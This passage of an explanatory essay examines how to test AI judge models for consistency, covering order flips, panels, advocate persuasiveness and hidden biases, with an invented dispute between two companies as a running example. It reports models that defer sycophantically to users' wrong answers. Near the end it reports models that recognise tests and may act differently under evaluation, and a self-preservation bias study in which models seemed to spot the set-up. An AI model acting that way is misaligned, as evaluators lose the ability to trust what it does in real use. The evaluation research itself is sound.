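Letting the model reason for longer didn't clearly reduce flips in the appeals. In another study, Feng, Wang and colleagues found that one open model, gpt-oss-120b, became slightly more consistent as they raised its reasoning level from low to high.

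*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models deferred to a user's wrong guess in the prompt when they answered directly and when they reasoned step by step. On questions that Qwen-2.5-7B had answered correctly without the guess, it switched to the user's answer 38.3% of the time when answering directly and 8.2% when reasoning. Most of the other models also switched less often when reasoning, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched more often, rising from 8.1% to 17.2%.

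Reasoning could also disguise a model's deference to the user. On questions with no right answer, models that drifted towards the user's view tended to write one-sided arguments that ignored the trade-offs. An opinion for Birch can therefore read well even if the model favoured Birch partly because Birch was asking, so a reviewer would do well to check whether it addresses Alder's best point.

A more promising use of reasoning is to have the model set its criteria before it hears the parties. Feng, Wang and colleagues had models write criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, which cut inconsistency by 16.1%. In the jar dispute, the model could first write down what an email must show to extend a delivery date, then apply those criteria whichever party's account comes first. None of these experiments tried this on legal rulings. The criteria could themselves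 favour one side, so the parties should see them.

Panels of models help only a little. When Feng, Wang and colleagues combined three strong models, inconsistency on hard pairs fell from 25.0% for the best single member to 24.5%. For a weaker panel, it fell from 41.5% to 40.0%. Having copies of one model debate in different roles mostly increased inconsistency, with Qwen3-4B's rate on hard pairs rising from 38.6% to 65.1%.

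Majority voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the small model Qwen3-1.7B to judge the same comparisons repeatedly and took the majority verdict. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, because the model kept making the same errors. Mixing model families helped less than using independent judges would have.

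A panel can even strengthen a bias its members share. If three judges each pick the second-listed party 60% of the time, and their votes are otherwise independent, the majority picks it 65% of the time. Haiku, Magistral and Mistral all favored the second-listed party in the appeals, so a panel of those three would be a poor choice. Showing each order to half the panel removes that party's advantage, which is another way of averaging over the two orders.

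Some evidence favours debates. Yang, Hou and Yang found that pairing Qwen3-1.7B with a much stronger model raised the accuracy of the final decisions by about 30 percentage points. But they warn against attributing the gain to the discussion, because their program counted any unreadable first-round answer as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often that happened. In a court, the same rule would count every unreadable ruling as a win for whichever party was in position A.

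### Reporting the flips that a correction hides

Averaging over both orders makes the published ruling symmetrical, so neither company gains from its place in the file, but the individual rulings remain as unstable as before. If a company has a 70% chance of winning in one order and a 40% chance in the other, one run in each order gives different winners 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. A tester who looks only at the averaged result would find no lean towards either position, and a reader of the court's report would not learn how large an effect had been averaged out.

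*Who Judges Matters* ranks chatbots using scores that combine the verdicts from both orders. These scores don't show how often a verdict reversed when the order changed, but the paper gives the rates in its appendix. The raw verdicts reversed in 55.4% of comparisons, with rates ranging from 42.1% for the Qwen judge to 78.8% for Gemma.

Averages across cases hide instability in the same way. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4.1-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, a split that could easily arise by chance, but position had a significant effect on 24 of them. In the appeals, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning gave the first party the same share of wins, but GPT-5-nano flipped about five times as often.

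Whoever runs a corrected judge model should therefore publish the flip rate before correction, the repeat noise, and the share of cases that went to a fallback. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also recommends reporting the share of readable answers, the rule for unreadable ones, and, for panels, how much the judges' errors overlap. The parties also need the figures for their own case. Alder has grounds to ask for a human judge if it learns that Birch won seven of ten runs when listed first and four of ten when listed second.

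## What passing the test proves about an AI judge

Suppose a judge model names Birch Glass in all eight versions of the jar dispute, every time the tester runs them. Then its decision didn't depend on the order of the names, which party was the plaintiff, or who submitted the file. It may have depended on the merits or on something else.

Failing the test supports a firmer conclusion than passing it. Both versions of the case in a flipped pair have the same merits, so the merits can't explain why the rulings differ, whether or not the dispute has a right answer.

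For disputes with a right answer, each flipped pair has one wrong ruling, and each steady pair has either none or two. If the flip rate is *F*, the share of wrong rulings is therefore between *F*/2 and 1 − *F*/2. At a flip rate of 20%, between 10% and 90% of the rulings are wrong. At a flip rate of zero, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The judge model that always favours the seller passes all four exchanges, so even a bad judge can get a perfect score. Only a decisive change in the facts would reveal this model's bias.

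Here are three invented judges, each deciding 100 disputes in both orders. The seller deserves to win in half of them.

| Judge | Flip rate | Correct rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the seller | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | About 50% | About 50% |
| Gets 90 disputes right and picks the first-listed party in the other 10 | 10% | 95% |

A tester who chose by flip rate alone would pick the first judge over the third.

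### A steady judge with an answer key

Party swaps are used for disputes with no known correct ruling, so they can't measure how often a judge that passes is wrong. Fluri and colleagues could measure errors in one of their legal experiments because it used cases that the European Court of Human Rights had already decided. They built a classifier on legal-BERT, a small language model for legal text, to read the facts of a case and predict whether the Court would find a violation. It was right 81.6% of the time.

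For 500 of these cases, the researchers picked ten facts per case at random and had GPT-3.5-turbo reword each one three ways, changing one fact at a time. They checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. The classifier was very consistent, and changed its answer only when its original prediction was close to 50%.

So a model that was wrong in more than one case in six did well on a consistency test. Rewording random facts also did not reveal that the model was much more likely to find a violation wrongly than to miss one. Its precision of 81.4% and recall of 93.3% imply that it missed about 7% of the real violations but found a violation in about 41% of the cases where the Court had found none.

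Fluri and colleagues then reworded the fact that was most important according to the classifier's internal weights. Half of its "no violation" answers changed to "violation", while only 7% of answers changed in the other direction. The classifier failed badly this time, even though the cases and the type of check were the same as before.

A party swap has the same weakness if it changes only the header. A judge model's ruling might stay the same when the parties trade places, yet still depend on whether the prompt says that Alder's buyer "replied" or "responded". Rewording the sentences around the email would be a useful extra check, but a small slip could change the legal meaning. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rewordings may have been unsound despite the manual check.

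In their other legal experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using criminal records collected by the news organisation ProPublica. Nobody can say for certain who deserved bail, but a worse record shouldn't improve a suspect's chances. So for each suspect, the researchers wrote five versions with a worse record and five with a better one.

At temperature zero, the model broke this rule for 78 suspects, or 5%. Most of those cases involved an answer of "undecided", and only ten were changes between yes and no. Fluri and colleagues think the rate was low because each record contained so few details that the model could apply a simple rule. A simple rule can be consistent but terrible. A judge that denied bail to everyone, for example, would have had no violations.

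### Steady judges that disagree

An experiment on real customer disputes suggests that two judges might disagree about the result for Birch and Alder even if both are steady. The disputes came from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and concerned things like unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Lemon sends some complaints to Kleros, a platform on which randomly selected members of the public act as jurors. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes how researchers gave 99 of these cases to AI models, with the same instructions and decision rules the human jurors had received.

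ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, so they must have named different winners in at least 11 disputes. Claude's total was closer to the human result. Both models sided with the company in most cases, though the article cites the difference between them as a sign that models can have opposite leanings.

The researchers also ran the cases through Claude Opus 4.8. Its rulings matched those of Opus 4.7 in 88 of the 99 cases, but ten of the other 11 changed from a win for the customer to a win for the company, so the customer's wins fell from 14 to five. The article mentions no repeat runs, so some of the changes may be noise, but chance alone would rarely produce a ten-to-one split (*p* ≈ 0.012 on a sign test).

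Agreement on 88 of 99 cases (89%) is only modestly above chance. Two judges who sided with Lemon as often as these two did, but in randomly chosen cases, would agree about 82% of the time. A judge that always ruled for Lemon would agree with ChatGPT in 96 of the 99 cases.

According to the article, the newer Claude applied the burden of proof more strictly than the older one. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 to a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the charge to the customer. The older model treated this as a strong case of fraud. The newer one accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but ruled that the customer still hadn't proved the claim. Neither approach depends on which party is named first, so both models could pass a test that swaps the order and still reach opposite results for the customer.

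The article doesn't describe any party swap. The customers were complaining and Lemon was defending, so a lean towards companies would look the same as a lean towards defendants. Separating the two would require a version in which Lemon asks for a declaration that it owes nothing and the customer still has the burden of proof. The article's three writers all have roles at Kleros, which provides panels of jurors, so they have an interest in recommending panels of models, but they have published their data.

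Rizner and Krzus found much larger differences in their 158,388 decisions on whether to break a contract for a better deal and compensate the other side. Lawyers have long disagreed about such breaches. Oliver Wendell Holmes saw a contractual duty as simply a prediction that whoever breaks the contract must pay damages. Seana Shiffrin argues that damages alone can't make up for deliberately breaking a promise.

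Without instructions to act as an attorney, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro did so 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. All the models correctly calculated the price at which a breach would become profitable, about $2,001, so arithmetic errors don't explain why their advice differed.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were also very steady. GPT-5 gave the same answer every time, so its repeat noise on these questions was zero. If Opus recommended a breach 3.9% of the time, two runs on the same question would disagree at most 7.5% of the time on average. A client could get almost perfectly repeatable advice from either model, but the two models could recommend opposite actions.

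Adding a clause that fixed the damages in advance made the models more willing to recommend a breach, by 8.9 points on average and 19.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People react similarly to such clauses. A party swap wouldn't reveal this effect, because the clause appears in both versions.

This study doesn't seem to have varied which party asks for advice either. In Rizner's summary, the models advise only the party thinking of breaking its promise. (Rizner works for Filevine, the legal technology company that issued the working paper.) The 96-point gap is therefore evidence of how models differ when advising one side, and it may not hold for models that are given both sides' arguments and must choose a winner.

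### When the better advocate wins

A judge model can also treat the parties symmetrically and still reward whoever has the better lawyer. In an order reversal, each argument moves with its party. If Alder's argument is more persuasive, Alder may win in both positions, leaving the ruling unchanged.

The main experiment by Suttle and Lillis measured how much the advocate affects the ruling. Each advocate model argued for randomly chosen sides, so it should have won about half its trials if only the merits mattered. If two advocates win *m₁* and *m₂* of their *n* trials against each other, the judge's persuadability is |*m₁* − *m₂*|/(2*n*). It is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins.

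Averaged over all pairings of advocates, persuadability ranged from 0.08 to about 0.20 across the judge set-ups, meaning the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of trials. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%. The formula counts whichever advocate won more often as the stronger, so with roughly 100 trials per pairing, coin tosses would give about 54% rather than 50%. The lowest average is only about 4 percentage points above that.

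These percentages understate how much a stronger advocate helps a litigant. If the stronger advocate wins a share *w* of trials, switching from the weaker to the stronger raises a party's chance of winning by 2*w* − 1. That is 16 points when *w* is 58% and 40 points when it is 70%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking, the average gain from switching was over 30 points, compared with about 18 from being listed second.

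Scoring this as an error would be a mistake, because judges are supposed to respond to arguments. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that legal content matters. In eight tests, they had the same model argue both sides, but gave only one side the arguments from the real case. That side won more often in all eight, usually by a small margin. But the judge models consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The models may have been responding to something the graduates didn't value, although the graduates often disagreed with each other too.

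Low persuadability isn't necessarily good either. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability score, which could have meant it relied on its own view of the law. To check, Suttle and Lillis asked the models to rule without any arguments, then showed them an argument for the losing party in a fresh prompt. GPT-5-nano changed its ruling 82% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger thinking budget. GPT-5-nano probably scored low because it failed to tell a strong argument from a weak one when it saw both.

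A tester can measure the effect of argument quality by writing a strong and a weak argument for each company. One version of the case gives Birch its strong argument and Alder its weak one, and the other does the reverse. The tester should report the result separately from the flip rate, as a change in Birch's chance of winning. Suttle and Lillis think that how much influence an advocate should have is a political question.

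### Whether flips matter when either answer is defensible

A defender of an AI judge could object that flips in hard cases are harmless. Suttle and Lillis themselves say that in many legal contexts either answer may be defensible. If a competent judge could have ruled for Birch or for Alder, then neither company has a right to win, and it hardly matters what decided the case. Litigants already accept that their result may depend on which judge they get.

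Like cases must be treated alike. Suppose two suppliers have the same contract, get the same email from the same buyer, and deliver equally late. The clerk lists the supplier first in one file and second in the other, and the AI judge awards one supplier $30,000 and the other nothing. Each ruling looks reasonable on its own, but the losing supplier can fairly object that its case differed only in the order of the parties. A judge may choose between two defensible readings of the email, but the reason for the choice should apply equally to the next supplier.

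This reply also counts against random noise, since two identical suppliers could get different results by chance. A one-sided lean is worse in practice because the same kind of party loses each time, and anyone who can influence the order of the file can exploit it. If a court uses one model for every case, a litigant also can't hope to draw a judge with a different lean.

The objection does show that testers should be careful about what they call an error. The rule that at least half the flip rate consists of wrong rulings applies only where there is a right answer. For the split appeals, it would be more accurate to say that the facts and the law didn't settle the winner in 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's pairs. Treating like cases alike also isn't enough to make a good judge, since the judge that always favours sellers does it perfectly.

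### Could a model recognise the test?

A pass would mean less if the model gave consistent rulings only when it suspected a test, and there is good evidence that models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. It scored their answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counting as half. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best.

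The experiment measured what models can do when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. A judge model in a party-swap test sees only one version of the case per run, so it can't check which company it named in the other. It could still become more consistent by trying harder to ignore the order of the names.

An experiment outside law weakly suggests that this can happen. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In one prompt, the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold. In the matching prompt, the good cause got the money if the estimate was below it. The bet doesn't affect the true number, but most models shifted their estimates in the direction that helped the good cause.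 The bias was somewhat lower in answers whose reasoning mentioned a test, though this doesn't prove that noticing the test reduced it.

Telling a model about a test doesn't always help it pass. In their forecasting experiments, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 that they were checking whether its answers to a question and its opposite were consistent, and had it write out the opposite question first. Large inconsistencies between those answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large inconsistencies between answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. When a different prompt told GPT-4 that the test was about rewording, the rewording rate was 14.4%, still above the original 12.5%. The prompts also included instructions on how to answer, which may explain the improvement on opposite questions.

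*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also used a role reversal. It compared a model's answers when it played the AI system already in use with its answers when it played the possible replacement. Some models appeared to recognise the set-up and adjust their answers, so the measured bias may be too low.

A model can also pass the test and still be biased in practice, even if it doesn't recognise the test. In the hiring experiments of *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), instructions against bias worked almost perfectly in simplified prompts, but adding background about the company Meta produced a racial bias of 6% to 9% in all three frontier models tested. The short, tidy versions of the jar dispute may similarly understate a judge model's bias. A real file with letters, invoices and irrelevant emails would be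 a harder test.

None of these experiments involved a ruling between two parties, so they don't show that any judge model behaves better under a party-swap test than in court. A tester can check for this effect by running the same matched pairs with and without a sentence saying they are part of an evaluation. If the sentence lowers the flip rate, the model is more consistent when told it is being tested, and the lower rate is a poor guide to its behaviour in court. If the rate stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have detected the test without the sentence.
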